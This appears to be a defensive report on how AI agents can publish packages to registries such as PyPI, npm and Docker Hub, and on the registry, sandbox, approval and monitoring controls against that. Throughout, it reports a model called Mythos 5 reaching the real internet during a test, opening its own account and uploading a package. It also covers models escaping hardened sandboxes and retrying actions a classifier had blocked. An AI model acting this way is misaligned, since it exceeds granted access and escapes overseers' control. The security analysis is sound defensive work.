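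The malicious images collected cloud credentials, login keys and passwords from the machines that ran them. Docker told affected users to replace every credential those machines could reach. If a user had given the container control over Docker itself, which is a common way to run Trivy, Docker advised treating the whole machine as compromised. Replacing a stolen credential stops the attacker from using it again, but does not recover any data already copied.

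### Relative reachability

Researchers have tried to define irreversible side effects precisely enough to train agents to avoid them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward according to how much harder its action makes it to reach other states of the world, compared with doing nothing:

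*penalty = (1/n) × the sum over all n states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)*

Here R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s if it tries its best. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can certainly get there eventually and 0 if it can't get there at all. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

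In a simplified example with only three possible states of the world, an agent uploads a package and somebody downloads it immediately.

| State | R after doing nothing | R after uploading | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package was never public | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The package is on the registry, and others have copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The package is deleted, but others have copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. If the agent then deletes the package, the deletion adds no further penalty but doesn't cancel the first one, because the first state is still out of reach. Editing a file on the programmer's laptop, with the old version saved, would have a penalty of 0. The 0.33 has no meaning by itself, since it depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

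An agent may have to take some irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, an example Krakovna and colleagues give. They multiply the penalty for such actions by an adjustable factor, so that a large enough reward can outweigh it. An agent whose user has asked it to publish a release should still do so.

The first download may come a few minutes after the upload, and until then the agent could still delete the package without leaving copies. A penalty based only on the moment right after the upload would therefore miss most of the harm. Krakovna and colleagues compare this kind of action to putting a vase on a conveyor belt, where it stays intact until it reaches the end and breaks. Their solution is to compare how the world would unfold with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing further in either case.

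In one of the small grid worlds used to test the relative reachability penalty, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. It could push the box into a corner, where it would stay permanently, or take a longer route that left the box movable. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route. With a simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return exactly to the baseline state, it pushed the box into the corner, because both routes made an exact return impossible and so received the maximum penalty. For the same reason, the simpler penalty would not distinguish between uploading one package and uploading a hundred.

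Relative reachability has some serious gaps when applied to uploaded packages. One is that it doesn't penalize harm to other people if every listed state stays reachable. Suppose malware steals a company's password, an attacker reads its customers' records, and the company sets a new password. If the list of states includes only whether the company has a secret, working password, the penalty is 0 because the company has one again. Adding a state in which nobody has read the records would fix this example, but somebody would have to think of it in advance.

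The formula also weights all states equally, so a permanent line in a public log could count as much as the loss of customers' privacy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. They also note that the measure accounts for the time needed to reach a state, but not the effort or other resources. A company that can recover only by rebuilding all its servers may therefore score much the same as one that only has to change a password.

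Perhaps the most worrying gap is that the formula counts only losses. An agent that steals credentials or opens new accounts can reach more states than before, and the formula doesn't penalise that. A variant penalises gains as well as losses, but Krakovna and colleagues say it can hinder useful changes.

Nobody could calculate the exact measure for the real internet, because that requires comparing every pair of states and simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing. An approximation would depend on what the agent believes about the world, and Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI was a simulation. In a simulation, the operator can reset everything, so an upload is reversible.

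### How much can be repaired, and who pays

One could argue that "irreversible" overstates the harm in most of these cases. Administrators can lift a quarantine, and owners can replace a stolen token. PyPI automatically revokes any of its tokens that appear on a public website. Scanners that run malware in a sealed environment lose almost nothing, and Anthropic describes only one security vendor as losing credentials in the PyPI run.

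I think this reply is largely right about the typical upload, which mirrors and scanners download and nobody else notices.

Repair is difficult because it depends on knowing who was affected. Docker can publish the digests of bad images and ask people to search for them, but it can't search their machines. An owner who never hears that their token was stolen won't replace it.

Most of the repair work also falls on people who didn't cause the problem. The publisher can delete a package in a minute, but each affected company has to search its caches, replace its credentials and work out what the thief may have read. Mirror operators have to remove their own copies. In the Claude Code case, developers with legitimate forks temporarily lost their repositories because of someone else's packaging mistake.

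Dealing with these packages also takes registry administrators' time. In 2024, PyPI said that asking its volunteer administrators for extra hours was not sustainable. It kept the quarantine controls simple because administrators often have to use them from a phone at night, at weekends and on holidays.

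## Controls on registry accounts and publishing credentials

Most registry controls against account misuse check that whoever uploads a package is entitled to publish it. This helps when someone steals a token or an agent uses one it shouldn't, but not when an agent opens its own account, as Mythos 5 did, because the agent is then the rightful owner of whatever it publishes.

### Two-factor login

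A two-factor login requires a password and something else, usually a short code from a phone app or a touch on a hardware key. An attacker can use a fake website to trick a person into typing in the code. A hardware key works only with the real site's address, so it resists this kind of phishing.

PyPI has required a second factor from every account since 1 January 2024. It is the only registry running its own accounts that enforces this completely, according to *two factor authentication across package registries* (Nesbitt, 2026). PyPI prepared for the change by giving 4,000 hardware keys to maintainers of popular projects. By the end of 2025, PyPI reported that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant second factor.

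A second factor protects an account against somebody who has learned the password, but it does not show who opened the account. In the 2025 spam campaign, for example, the first account had a verified email address, a second factor and an API token on 9 June, over two weeks before the first project appeared. The spammers then opened 46 accounts in three hours and another 207 in four hours on a later day. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), the registry's administrators first heard of the problem on 8 July, from a user whose model had recommended a project that didn't exist.

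### Limits on tokens

The upload tool needs only a token, so the damage a token can do depends on what it covers and how long it works.

Suppose the programmer with the date-handling bug keeps a PyPI token on the laptop where the agent works. If the token covers the whole account, the agent can create new projects and release new versions of every existing one. If it covers only a project called `payroll-tools`, the agent can't use it to publish the date-handling code as a new project, but it can put that code into a new version of `payroll-tools`. That might be worse, because that project may already have users.

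PyPI's tokens are long-lived, and PyPI warns that a thief can use one long after stealing it. npm allows tighter limits. GitHub's *General availability of granular access token on npm* (2023) describes tokens whose owner can set an expiry date, limit use to certain packages and a range of network addresses, and choose read or write access. CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds, told its customers that npm tokens with write access now last at most 90 days.

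Expiry dates help with tokens forgotten in old configuration files, but not against a thief who uses a token the day it is stolen. A network restriction can stop a thief on another machine, but not an agent on the owner's laptop.

### Trusted publishing

Many projects already build releases with an automated workflow, a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs when a maintainer marks a new version. Trusted publishing lets the workflow prove its identity each time, so nobody has to store a token. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains the mechanism, which works like this with GitHub:

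1. The project's owner registers on PyPI which code repository and which workflow file may publish the project.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends this statement to PyPI, which verifies the signature and compares the names with the owner's registration.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within 15 minutes.
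5. The workflow uploads the release with that token.

Someone who steals a short-lived token has only minutes to use it. PyPI also lets an owner set up publishing with these tokens before a project's first release. Willison (2025) noted that crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, still required people to publish the first release by hand.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* advises owners to treat a trusted publisher like a token. If they wouldn't let some code use their token, that code shouldn't be able to start the publishing workflow either. Many coding agents can commit to a project's repository, and by default, anyone who can commit freely can also change that workflow. Removing the token from a developer's laptop therefore doesn't by itself prevent such an agent from making a release.

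### Human approval of a release

An owner can close much of that gap with a protected deployment environment, a GitHub setting that pauses the publishing job until a named reviewer approves it. The job can't request an upload token while it is waiting. The owner can also register the environment with PyPI along with the workflow, and PyPI then accepts releases only from jobs that ran in that environment.

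Approving a release takes a maintainer little more than a click. snarky.ca's *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* recommends requiring approval, and suggests creating the environment even if it does nothing at first, so that the owner can easily add reviewers later.

However, the reviewer approves a job and may never look at the files it will upload. The approval also happens on GitHub, so it doesn't apply to an upload made with an ordinary PyPI token. Owners who switch to trusted publishing should therefore delete their old tokens.

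npm's version of approval, called staged publishing, takes place in the registry itself. A workflow uploads a version to a queue, npm scans it for malware, and a maintainer then approves or rejects it with a second factor. Nobody can install the version before that. The maintainer can inspect the exact archive that users will get. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) says the approval requirement applies to staged releases from trusted publishers too.

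PyPI has no such queue yet. *PEP 694*, a draft proposal to replace its upload process, would add one. Nesbitt also mentions a June 2026 proposal to add staged releases separately.

Both kinds of approval depend on the agent being unable to give approval itself. A hardware key in a maintainer's pocket meets this condition, but a logged-in browser that the agent controls may not.

### Attestations

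An attestation is a signed record of where a file came from. On PyPI it can link a file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. PyPI verifies each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail, having found that many older signatures on the site could not be verified (PyPI, 2024).

An attestation doesn't show that code is safe, because a criminal's own workflow can build malware and produce a valid attestation for it. Attestations are more useful for noticing a change. PyPI's *security model* points out that if every release of a project has come from one repository, a user can automatically detect when the next comes from another or has no attestation.

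Few users check a file's origin before installing it. In November 2026, PyPI added a security tab and warnings about a file's origin. Pogorelec (2026) describes these changes in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* as a way to help developers verify files before installing them, but an agent that runs an install command never opens the tab.

The installer pnpm can do the checking itself, through an optional setting introduced in November 2025 that blocks a version if its publication records are weaker than those of an earlier version. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install, 14 of them because of one legitimate security fix that its maintainers had published by hand. The setting also can't protect a package that has never had stronger records, and only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in the study had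 any. It raised 17 flags on real malicious releases, but Santos-Grueiro concludes that attackers with the same access could have avoided 15 of those flags.

The setting might work better against accidents. An agent that publishes from a laptop with the developer's token isn't trying to imitate the project's usual workflow, so its release would lack the usual attestation. pnpm would then refuse to install it if the project's earlier releases had attestations and the user had turned the setting on. Nobody seems to have tested this.

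### How many projects use them

Trusted publishing accounted for about 10% of PyPI uploads in February 2024 and more than 25% by October 2025, according to a talk at Open Source Summit North America (2026). More than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, and 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, according to PyPI's review of that year.

The figures look much lower when researchers count packages instead of uploads. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found attestations for 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. Santos-Grueiro found them for 40% of the sampled packages on PyPI and 43% on npm.

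These results are compatible. Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and counted a package if any of its releases had an attestation. A full registry includes many packages that nobody has updated for years, and old releases don't gain attestations later. The packages that people install most probably have attestations more often than the 2% to 6.6% found across registries, but even in Santos-Grueiro's more active sample, most packages had none.

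### PyPI's 14-day rule

A PyPI release can contain several files, such as one for each type of computer. Until July 2026, an owner could add files to a release even years after publishing it. Someone who stole the owner's token could have done the same, and so reached people who had deliberately stayed on an old version.

PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack that added files to an old release. Discussion of the rule began in January 2024 and stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The litellm and telnyx attacks revived it in March 2026. PyPI's staff then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 (0.4%) had added a file for Python 3.14 more than two weeks after a release. Those projects can publish a new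 version instead.

The rule imposes little burden, but its benefit is narrow. It wouldn't have prevented the two attacks that revived the discussion, because the malware in both came in new releases.

### npm's credentials in late 2026

npm is partway through removing the credentials that are easiest to steal. It revoked its oldest type of token, the classic token, in December 2025, a change that Socket calls one of the most disruptive in npm's recent history. Publishing now requires either a second factor or one of these:

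| Credential | What it allows | Limits and planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Token that bypasses the second factor | Direct publishing | Can't create tokens or change maintainers since August 2026; due to lose direct publishing around January 2027 |
| Stage-only token, available since September 2026 | Submitting a version for approval | Can still move version labels and mark versions as deprecated |
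| Trusted publisher | Submitting a version for approval | Can publish directly only if the owner allows it |

GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that before the August restriction, a thief with a leaked token could add a maintainer or create more tokens, and so keep control of the account after the owner revoked the first token. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) offers the stage-only token to projects that can't yet move to trusted publishing.

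The default for trusted publishers, which leaves direct publishing off, is also recent. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that owners keep it off, so that a compromised workflow "can't push straight to the registry". According to npm's *trusted publishers*, setups created before 20 May 2026 can still publish directly, so early adopters lack this protection unless they change their settings. Owners can also set a package to reject all ordinary tokens.

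In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a flaw affecting packages with about 10 million downloads. npm also now cancels any new trusted-publishing setup without a successful release within 48 hours (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). The first release ties the setup to the repository's permanent identity, not just its name.

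Staged publishing works only for packages that already exist on npm, according to InfoQ's *npm stage available* (2026). The first release under a new name therefore gets the malware scan but no human approval through the queue, a gap that matters more for agents.

### Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry

Container registries have looser requirements for publishers. According to Nesbitt, Docker Hub doesn't require a second factor, and it supports codes from a phone app but not hardware keys. Its access tokens can be set to expire and can be limited to read-only access.

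GitHub's container registry uses ordinary GitHub accounts. GitHub requires a second factor from groups of users it selects for their privileges or activity. In 2024, it reported that 95% of those it had targeted the previous year had enrolled. A GitHub workflow can push an image with a token that GitHub creates for that one job. This gives much the same protection as trusted publishing, and it likewise depends on the workflow.

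On both registries, an image's name normally begins with the name of the account that owns it. A stranger can't publish under that prefix without the owner's credentials. But OpenAI's agents had credentials when they pushed images to an outside account, so this restriction would not have stopped them.

### The controls against the three routes

This table compares the controls on all three ways a model can cause a package to appear on a registry. It includes sign-up checks and naming rules, which apply before anyone publishes a package.

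| Control | Someone else registers an invented name | The agent opens its own account | Someone uses existing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | No effect | No effect | Stops a stolen password, but not a stolen token |
| Project-scoped token | No effect | No effect | Confines uploads to one project |
| Expiring token | No effect | No effect | Stops late use of a stolen token |
| Trusted publishing | No effect | No effect | Leaves no long-lived token to steal |
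| Human approval | No effect | No effect | Stops releases that the maintainer rejects |
| Attestations | Little effect | Little effect | Reveal an unusual origin, if anyone checks |
| 14-day rule | No effect | No effect | Protects old releases only |
| Sign-up checks | Little effect | Delay the agent and may stop it | No effect |
| Reserved names | Block the names on the list | Block the names on the list | Little effect |
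| Organisation namespaces | Block names under another owner's prefix | Block names under another owner's prefix | No effect |
| Private-index priority | Protects a company's internal names | Protects a company's internal names | No effect |

The first seven controls have almost no effect in the first two columns, because an agent with its own account sets up its own second factor, creates its own tokens and approves its own releases. A company could impose all of these controls on its developers' accounts, and an agent could still publish a package from an account the company does not know about.

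This makes Mythos 5 the wrong example to use when arguing for the seven controls. The controls are still worthwhile, since uploads with existing credentials can reach far more people.

### The stolen token behind litellm

The litellm attack shows how the controls on existing credentials fit together. The attackers reached PyPI through the Trivy scanner:

1. litellm's automated workflow ran Trivy, which it requested by a label that could later point to different code.
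2. Attackers compromised Trivy, and the workflow picked up the malicious version.
3. The malicious code exposed an API token for PyPI.
4. The attackers used the token to upload new versions of litellm.

Trusted publishing would have broken this chain at the third step, because the project would have had no long-lived token for the malware to find. PyPI recommended it to the maintainers of litellm and telnyx, and both projects have since adopted it. Pinning Trivy to a specific commit hash would have broken the chain one step earlier, because the workflow would have kept running the code the maintainers originally chose.

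The other controls would have done less. PyPI already required a second factor, but not for uploads made with a token. Limiting the token to litellm wouldn't have stopped the attackers from uploading bad versions of litellm. An expiry date would have helped only if the token had expired before the theft or very soon after. A protected environment on GitHub wouldn't have stopped them either, because they didn't need litellm's workflow to upload. An approval queue in the registry, like npm's, would have held the bad versions until a maintainer looked at them, and I think this is the strongest argument for PyPI to build one.

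Trusted publishing fails if an attacker controls the workflow that the registry trusts. PyPI receives a genuine statement from GitHub that the publishing request comes from the right workflow in the right repository, but it cannot detect that the workflow is running the attacker's code. The resulting attestation is also genuine, because that workflow did build the file. PyPI warns that weaknesses in a workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise".

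If Trivy had run in the same job that published litellm, trusted publishing might not have protected the project. PyPI recommends a separate publishing job that only fetches the finished files and uploads them. This keeps scanners and other outside tools away from the upload token. A separate job doesn't help if malware altered the files during the build. A human reviewer would probably notice a release that nobody had planned, but might well approve a planned one that contained malware.

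Attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics even though it used both trusted publishing and attestations. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, says the attestations let investigators work out what the attackers had done. That is useful, but only after the harm has occurred. In a similar case in spring 2026, attackers compromised elementary-data's own workflow. Larson recommends trusted publishing over long-lived tokens in guidance for registries, but also says that trusted publishing is "not a panacea".

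### Sign-up checks

Sign-up checks are the main registry control on an agent that has no account. PyPI requires new users to solve a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) and verify an email address, limits how fast accounts can register, and blocks a list of email services. It added these checks over the years in response to abuse, according to its *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024).

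They are much better at stopping a spammer who needs 250 accounts than an agent that needs only one.

In the Mythos 5 run, about 1,300 actions (70% of the total) came between the decision to publish and the upload. Most of them went into the search for an account. Anthropic says each run in its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If all actions took about equally long, the delay was about 7 to 24 hours.

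Most people would have given up long before that, but an agent has no reason to stop until its time or budget runs out. The delay would still have been valuable if somebody had been watching the run, because a long series of failed registrations is an obvious warning sign. Nobody was watching, so the checks only postponed the upload.

PyPI tightened its email controls in October 2026. It now checks the reputation of each new email address and rejects those it identifies as disposable, according to PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026). This might have stopped Mythos 5, or only made the search longer.

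Checking identity documents would presumably stop more agents. When Anthropic questioned the model at action 81 of the transcript, it said it would abort if it met what looked like genuine identity verification. I wouldn't rely on that answer, because in the original run the same model went on to spend hundreds of actions looking for a phone number.

### What stricter checks cost newcomers

A crude check can affect honest users. In June 2024, after a campaign of more than 160 spam projects, PyPI barred all new addresses from Outlook and Hotmail, two of the most common free email services. The ban lasted 28 months, during which a student with a Hotmail address had to get another one before publishing anything. PyPI could lift the ban because the new reputation check lets it judge individual addresses.

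Requiring identity documents would be a greater burden. Some developers don't have suitable documents, and some publish under a pseudonym for good reasons. PyPI, which has one full-time safety engineer, would also have to protect copies of everyone's documents.

Having a person review every new project is more attractive in principle, but it is hard to do on a large registry. CRAN, the main archive for the statistical language R, does this for every package it accepts, and it holds about 30,000 packages compared with about 929,000 on PyPI. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. Spending five minutes on each, which is not long enough to read much code, would take about 10,800 hours a year, or roughly six people working full time.

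A less burdensome option would be to hold only a new account's first package in Paterson's upload queue, for one day. Delaying an honest newcomer once by a day seems better than demanding documents. The delay would not have prevented the worst known harm in the Mythos 5 case, though, because the credentials leaked from a security company's scanner, which would have installed the package during the waiting period anyway.

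And even strict sign-up checks would do little about the stranger who registers an invented name.

### Who may claim a name

Controls on names are more promising against slopsquatting, because they don't depend on judging the person who applies.

The simplest control is a list of names that nobody may register. PyPI already has one, and could add the names that models commonly invent. All five models in Churilov's tests invented the same 88 Python names, and reserving those that are still unregistered would take PyPI almost no effort. But reserving all of the 205,000 or so names that Spracklen and colleagues collected would block many that developers might want for genuine projects, and the next models would invent others. A list of common inventions might also have missed the name that Mythos 5 registered, which it took from a fictional company's document.

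Companies can register likely names before an attacker does, as Lanyado and Eriksen did. But doing this on a large scale would break the registries' rules against empty packages, so it would be better if the registries reserved the names.

An organisation namespace, such as an npm prefix, reserves every name under it for the organisation, so an attacker can't register an invented name like `@opentelemetry/auto`. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, also ties packages to registered namespaces. Namespaces don't help when an AI model leaves out the prefix. For example, anyone could claim `react-codeshift` because it had no prefix.

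PyPI has organisations too, but they mainly help companies manage their projects, teams and billing. At the end of 2025, 7,742 organisations managed 9,059 projects, an average of just over one each.

The last control is on the user's side. A company with private packages can set its installers to fetch those names only from its own index. In the `acme-utils` example, the installer would then ignore the attacker's version 99.0.0 on npm, despite its high number. Signatures are not a substitute, because most of them prove who built a package, not which registry supplied it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) finds that only NuGet, the .NET registry, and Hex, the registry for Erlang and Elixir, offer a way to check which registry supplied a package. Even NuGet doesn't enforce this check by default during installation.

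Private-index priority covers only names already on the private index. An invented name isn't there, so an installer that falls back on the public registry will fetch whatever a stranger has uploaded under that name. A company can prevent this by turning off the fallback and adding approved packages to its index, but then someone has to approve every new package a developer or an agent asks for.

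## Controls on the agent: network access, approval and monitoring

An agent's operator can stop it from publishing before any request reaches a registry by limiting its network access, its credentials and what it may do without a person's approval. Some of these limits also work when an agent opens its own account, a case registries can do little about.

### Installing without publishing

Coding agents often download packages but rarely need to publish one, and the two tasks use different kinds of web request. Installers mostly send GET requests, which ask a server for a file. Publishing tools upload the package to the registry in a POST or PUT request, and website sign-up forms normally use POST too.

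Suppose a company wants the agent that fixes date bugs to install Python packages but never publish any. It could set the agent up like this:

1. The agent works in a sandbox with no internet connection.
2. The company opens one connection from the sandbox, to a mirror on its own network. The mirror fetches packages from PyPI and passes them to the agent, but refuses uploads.
3. If the company has no mirror, it instead connects the sandbox to PyPI through a proxy (a program that relays traffic) that lets only download requests through.
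4. The company keeps its PyPI token outside the sandbox.

The agent can still install a date library. If it tries to publish its own code, the mirror or proxy blocks the upload, and the agent also has no token to send.

According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of its coding agent, Codex, can restrict cloud tasks to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant only to retrieve information. This limit blocks some legitimate downloads, because git uses POST when it fetches code over the web. It also works better against publishing than against leaks, since a GET request can carry data out in its URL.

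A proxy can apply such a limit only if it can read the requests, which are normally encrypted. The proxy built into Claude Code checks only the hostname of each connection by default, although Anthropic offers an experimental setting that decrypts the traffic. Checking the hostname is enough to block uploads to PyPI, which receives them at a separate address, upload.pypi.org, but not to npm, which uses the same address for downloads and uploads. A careless wildcard can also allow PyPI's upload address. Docker's *Policies*, which covers the company's sandboxes for agents, gives an example rule for installing dependencies that allows every address ending in pypi.org.

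The mirror also needs protection from the agent. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the shared infrastructure that supplied their packages. A mirror that copies all of PyPI will also pass on slopsquatted packages, unless the company limits it to packages it has approved.

In Claude Code's sandbox for local machines, commands can by default read nearly the whole disk, including credential files, and the sandbox protects only the credentials that the developer lists. The developer can have it either remove an npm token or mask it. Removing the token keeps the agent from leaking it or publishing with it. With masking, commands see a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real token when a request goes to an allowed address. This keeps the agent from leaking the token, but the agent can still publish with it because npm receives a valid token.

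### An agent that opens its own account

Removing tokens does not stop an agent that registers an account and creates its own token, as Mythos 5 did. Limiting network access helps, because the agent needs the internet for every step.

If Mythos 5 had been able to connect only to a read-only mirror, it could not have registered or published anything, provided the mirror itself was secure. Allowing only GET requests would have let it read PyPI's sign-up page but not submit the form.

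A list of allowed hostnames gives weaker protection. PyPI's sign-up page is on pypi.org, where installers look up packages, so a company that allows package lookups by hostname also allows sign-ups. But PyPI requires a working email address, and a list limited to package registries includes no email provider. That would probably have stopped Mythos 5, which spent hundreds of actions looking for one. It wouldn't stop an agent that already has a mailbox, as an office assistant might.

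Long lists weaken this protection further. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to anything on it, including user-uploaded content. Agents can also publish on GitHub. Claude Code's cloud version deals with this by sending GitHub traffic through a separate proxy, which holds the user's real token outside the agent's machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before attaching the token.

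### What coding agents restrict by default

The main coding agents have very different defaults, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Cursor's *Security & Network* and GitHub's guide to the firewall for its Copilot agent:

| Agent | Default internet access | Public registries reachable by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | Full during setup, then off | Only during setup |
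| Codex, local | Off | No |
| Claude Code, cloud | A long list of allowed domains | Yes |
| Claude Code, local | No sandbox; permission settings decide which commands run | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot, cloud | A recommended list of allowed domains | Yes |
| Cursor, cloud | Unrestricted | Yes |

Only Codex blocks the agent itself from reaching the registries by default. If the user turns on internet access, Codex's preset list of common domains includes PyPI, npm and Docker. Cursor's cloud agents have the loosest defaults because they also run every terminal command without approval, whereas Cursor's ordinary agent needs approval for each one. Users can restrict the cloud agents' network access to a list of domains.

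These allowlists are meant to let agents install software, but they don't consistently block publishing. In Claude Code's cloud version, the default list includes pypi.org and some of its subdomains but not upload.pypi.org, so ordinary uploads to PyPI seem to be blocked. But the list includes the npm and Docker Hub registries, which accept uploads at the same addresses as downloads, so an agent with a credential for either could probably publish to it.

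Since April 2026, administrators have been able to tighten Copilot's default firewall settings for a whole organisation, as GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains. They can switch off the recommended list, allow an internal package registry and stop individual projects from adding exceptions. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request showing the address and the command, so a developer who reads it would learn of an attempted upload.

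The restrictions also have gaps. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover setup steps or the separate programs that connect the agent to outside tools, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Claude Code's local sandbox covers only shell commands. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, and some permission settings allow the rerun without asking the user. A company can turn off these retries. It also has to configure Claude Code not to start when the sandbox is unavailable, because otherwise commands run without one.

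Codex's split between setup and work leaves a less obvious gap. An agent without internet access can still add an invented package name to a project's requirements file. If the next task's setup script installs everything in that file, it does so with full internet access, and somebody may have registered the name by then.

### Approval before publishing

Human approval works well for publishing, which is rare and hard to undo. The same goes for opening an account, creating a token, adding a maintainer, and making a private repository, dataset or image public. Editing local files, running tests and building a package without uploading it shouldn't need approval. An unfamiliar package can do harm as soon as it is installed, but agents install packages so often that people would soon stop reading the approval prompts. A mirror of approved packages seems better for controlling installs.

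Existing products can prompt for some of these approvals. In Claude Code, a developer can write a rule that forces a prompt for certain commands, such as `git push`, even when the sandbox runs other commands automatically. A similar rule could cover `npm publish`. But Claude Code applies these rules to the text of the command, so a rule for `npm publish` may miss a script that publishes as one of its steps. Codex can request approval before the agent uses a connected app whose description mentions side effects, and OpenAI says it always does so if the description marks the action as destructive. These prompts depend on the description being accurate.

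A check that the agent can't control, such as a proxy that holds uploads or a registry approval queue like npm's, is more dependable. The proxy is better if the agent has its own registry account, because the agent could then approve its own release in the queue.

The little evidence on how carefully people review these requests is mostly discouraging. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives the need to reduce "constant permission prompts" as one reason for building a sandbox, since people who approve request after request pay less attention to each. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but the company's own specialists dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those specialists were judging training tasks rather than uploads, but they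 were presumably better informed than most people who see a prompt from a coding agent.

The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious change on GitHub is a better example of human review, but that maintainer was looking at a stranger's code, and another user had publicly warned that it contained malware. A developer who has already approved a dozen requests from a familiar agent is in a very different position, and nobody seems to have measured how often such developers catch an unwanted upload. A prompt that shows the package's name, the account and the list of files would at least give them something to check.

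### New rules for testing after July 2026

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. It found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. On 31 August, it published practices that it asks every organisation to follow when testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong in the PyPI run:

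| Practice | What happened in the PyPI run |
|---|---|
| No internet by default, checked before every evaluation | The environment was online, and nobody knew |
| A task that the model can solve within the exercise | It is unclear what solution the designers intended |
| A prompt that says what is in and out of scope | The prompt set no limits on where to look |
| Boundaries phrased as instructions | The prompt made a false statement about internet access |
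| Live monitoring that ends a run when the model leaves the scope | Nobody was watching |

The rule about phrasing is the least obvious of these. If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and this gave Mythos 5 a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply, but instructions are a weak barrier, since reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns in Anthropic's reruns.

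Before the evaluation, testers should also have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and with the internet off. Model API keys stay outside the sandbox. Testers who need internet access have to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. None of this applies to ordinary customers, whose models have the usual safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made similar changes after the GitHub incident. It is giving its hacking exercises the fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already had. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

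OpenAI has gone further by removing live internet access from frontier training altogether, Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This suggests that, at least with models this capable, a company can't configure a sandbox once and assume it stays sealed.

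OpenAI has also become faster at stopping its models. In August, it would halt a flagged process if nobody cleared the alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, a job stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping a model this quickly would limit a long attack, but an agent can upload a package in a few seconds, so a control has to act before the request leaves to prevent the upload.

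### Testing the monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. One of these monitors is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking the user about each step. A model called a classifier labels each proposed action as allowed or forbidden before it runs, unless the user has already allowed actions of that kind. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

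Anthropic found that this classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run. In the two other incidents, it would have denied 55% and 7%. Anthropic thinks the rate was so low in the last case possibly because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier has instructions not to block.

The 66% doesn't measure how much of the harm the classifier would have prevented, because the run would have taken a different course after the first denial. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action, and the classifier blocked it again. Anthropic expects that the classifier would have been broadly successful, but did too little testing to say how often the model would get past it. Anthropic also gives no separate figures for registering the account and uploading the package, the two actions that matter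 most here.

After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action. With two-thirds of its actions denied, Mythos 5 would almost certainly have triggered that question early. A developer might then have discovered that the agent was looking for email accounts, but in an unattended test nobody would have been there to answer.

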